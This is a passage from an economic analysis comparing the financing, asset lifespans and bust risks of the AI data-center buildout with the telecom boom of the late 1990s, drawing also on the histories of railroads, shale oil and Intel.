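The main difference between the two booms is getting smaller as data center builders rely less on cash flow and more on debt. In September, Van Nieuwerburgh's paper for Brookings projected that the five companies' capital expenditure would exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. A St. Louis Fed paper of November 19 on ten large technology companies found that data center builders' investment nearly equaled their operating cash flow, while chipmakers were still paying for their own expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt,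 St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes the same shift from cash flow to debt.

The Fed's "may soon" looks oddly cautious. Goldman Sachs expected the five companies to spend $750 billion in 2026, which is about 2.3% of annual US output of roughly $32 trillion and nearly twice the telecom share in 2000. Some of that money goes to warehouses and sites abroad, but probably not half. The Fed may be using a broader measure of the earlier boom that includes computers and software as well as networks.

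### The two booms point by point

The AI column below uses figures from earlier sections, except for the investment share, which comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's September paper. The telecom average comes from the March draft of the Brookings paper. In June 2001, the Deseret News reported the figure for active fiber.

| | Telecom boom | AI buildout |
|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of US output | 0.8% on average, 1996–2003; about 1.2% in 2000 | 3.6% on average, 2025–2032 (projected) |
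| Borrowers' debt and profits | Over $1 trillion worldwide; many new carriers had no profits | Debt below one year of EBITDA at four of the five companies, 4.3 years at Oracle; OpenAI loses money |
| Use of capacity | 5% of fiber active in mid-2001 | Amazon's customers use new chips almost as fast as it installs them |
| Life of the main assets | Decades for fiber | About three to six years for chips, 20 or more for buildings |
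| Supplier financing | Equipment makers lent to their customers (no reliable total) | Nvidia's backstop of up to $105 billion for one campus; Broadcom's guarantee of up to $29 billion for Anthropic's chips |
| Who lent | Largely junk-bond investors and banks; telecom was nearly half of new US junk bonds in 2000 | Investment-grade bond investors, with AI at 31% of new non-financial bonds in 2026; private credit funds and banks for weaker borrowers |

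The investment row probably exaggerates the difference, because the telecom average includes three years of bust, while the AI figure is a projection that assumes the boom continues through 2032. Even so, actual spending in 2026 is well above the telecom peak.

Fast construction also leaves less time to learn whether customers will come. Van Nieuwerburgh's September paper puts the five companies' capital expenditure at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, growth of about 33% a year. It projects more than $800 billion for 2026. During the telecom boom, US investment in communications equipment took about four years to double.

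The capacity row isn't quite a fair comparison either, because the 5% figure dates from after the crash had begun and the AI evidence comes from the middle of a boom. Carriers in 1999 would also have reported strong demand. Idle fiber was also partly deliberate, since a carrier already digging a trench could add spare strands cheaply. Idle chips would be much more expensive than idle fiber.

The AI boom resembles the telecom boom most closely in supplier financing. In the 1990s, makers of network equipment such as Lucent and Nortel lent new carriers money to buy their products. When the carriers failed, the suppliers lost both their customers and their loans. La Monica (2001) reported huge losses and thousands of layoffs at both companies. AI suppliers now use guarantees and shares in their customers more than direct loans, but these also lose value when orders fall. Nvidia and Broadcom are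 much more profitable than Lucent was, so they can absorb larger losses.

The last row favors AI lenders. Junk-bond buyers in 2000 had mostly lent to companies whose only business was the new network, while most of 2026's new AI bonds come from companies with other income. But the investors are also more cautious this time. A pension fund that would never have bought a new carrier's bonds may own a lot of Oracle's.

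### What a bust would leave behind

The fiber stayed in the ground after its owners failed, and its cheap capacity later carried streaming video and cloud computing. Optimists about AI argue from this history that even if investors lose money, everyone else will get useful infrastructure.

The argument was right about fiber, but the people who had paid for it didn't benefit. In 2003, the Singapore company ST Telemedia bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $400 million. Global Crossing had owed more than $12 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. The new owners could charge low prices because they didn't have to earn back what the network had cost.

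Fiber was also unusually easy to save for later. Glass barely wears out, and a carrier can raise the capacity of an old strand by replacing the equipment at each end. The carriers hadn't bought most of that equipment, which is the short-lived part, so they could wait until customers appeared. In June 2001, the carrier Qwest said that lighting a fiber cost one to two times as much as laying it, according to *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001). Those figures imply that unlit fiber had cost only a third to a half as much as a working line. Qwest was arguing that there was no real glut, which is hard to accept given what happened next.

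An AI company buys the short-lived part at the start. Of the $8.2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a campus, only $2.6 billion goes to the building and power supply. Suppose the campus stands idle for five years. The chips are then close to worthless. If the building and power supply last 20 years and lose value evenly, the remaining value is

$2.6 billion × 15/20 = $1.95 billion

That is 24% of the original cost, and it may be too high. Server racks used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, but current AI racks draw more than 100. A building designed for today's chips could need expensive changes to power and cool their successors. According to the March draft, companies can train AI models far from cities, but services that need quick responses work better near their users. A remote training campus might therefore be hard to convert to those services.

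The power connection may be the most valuable thing left. According to the March draft, grid access and permits can take several years to obtain, so a later buyer could save a lot of time by taking over a site that has them. A building that never received its chips would be the closest equivalent to unlit fiber, because its owner wouldn't have spent the other two-thirds of the money.

Chips would still be useful for a while after a bust. Researchers and startups could rent them cheaply, much as internet companies benefited from cheap bandwidth. But they would have to do it within a few years, whereas fiber was still usable a decade later for online video.

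### Railroads, shale oil and Intel

Trouble elsewhere can cut off an industry's funding, as it did for American railroads in the 1870s. A financial crisis in Europe led investors there to sell American railroad bonds, leaving more on the market than buyers would take. Railroads remained useful and companies later resumed building, but that didn't help a railroad that needed a new loan in 1873. A similar shock today could come from government debt or oil prices, even if AI revenue was on target.

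American shale drillers borrowed heavily when oil cost around $100 a barrel, and their extra output helped push the price below $30 by early 2016. Many went bankrupt even though they had found plenty of oil. Data center owners face the same risk if they all add capacity at once.

Intel is the most relevant case for a company like Alphabet. It was one of the world's most profitable chipmakers, and it borrowed to build factories while its main business was weakening. By the end of 2024, Intel owed about $50 billion, had suspended its dividend and had a credit rating in the BBB range. It hasn't defaulted, but bondholders can still lose money when a very safe borrower becomes an average one, because its older bonds fall in price.

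### Which borrowers resemble the telecom carriers

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resemble the established telephone companies of 2001 more than the carriers that failed. La Monica wrote that upstart carriers went bankrupt because they couldn't compete with the established companies. Those companies had paying customers before the boom and kept most of them afterward. The four tech companies' older businesses would probably protect their bondholders in the same way, but not their shareholders.

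Size and a good credit rating don't guarantee that a company can repay its debt. WorldCom was investment grade until May 2002, less than three months before it filed for bankruptcy. But WorldCom faked part of its reported profits, while the hyperscalers' reported cash flow already reflects the high cost of building data centers.

Oracle is harder to classify. Unlike most new telecom carriers, it had an established business before the AI boom, but its debt is high relative to its earnings and it depends heavily on OpenAI.

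The comparison fits neoclouds and special purpose vehicles best. Like the new telecom carriers, a neocloud borrows at high rates to buy equipment for one business, and it has little else to sell if rents fall.

A data center project can have much more debt relative to its value than its tenant does. At the vehicle that owns Meta's Louisiana campus, debt made up about 90% of the project's value, according to the March draft. Meta's own ratio at the end of 2025 was 25% using the accounting value of its equity, or 4% using the market value of its shares. Lenders to the vehicle receive 6.58% a year, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. They also have a guarantee from Meta, and no telecom bondholder had one from a company as strong.

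Projects without such a guarantee are more exposed. The March draft points out that if demand for computing fell, hyperscalers might move work out of leased data centers into ones they own. A landlord could then lose a tenant that was still able to pay. Investors seem to have noticed that data centers have become a riskier kind of property. Shares of listed data center landlords used to move about half as much as the stock market, and now move about as much.
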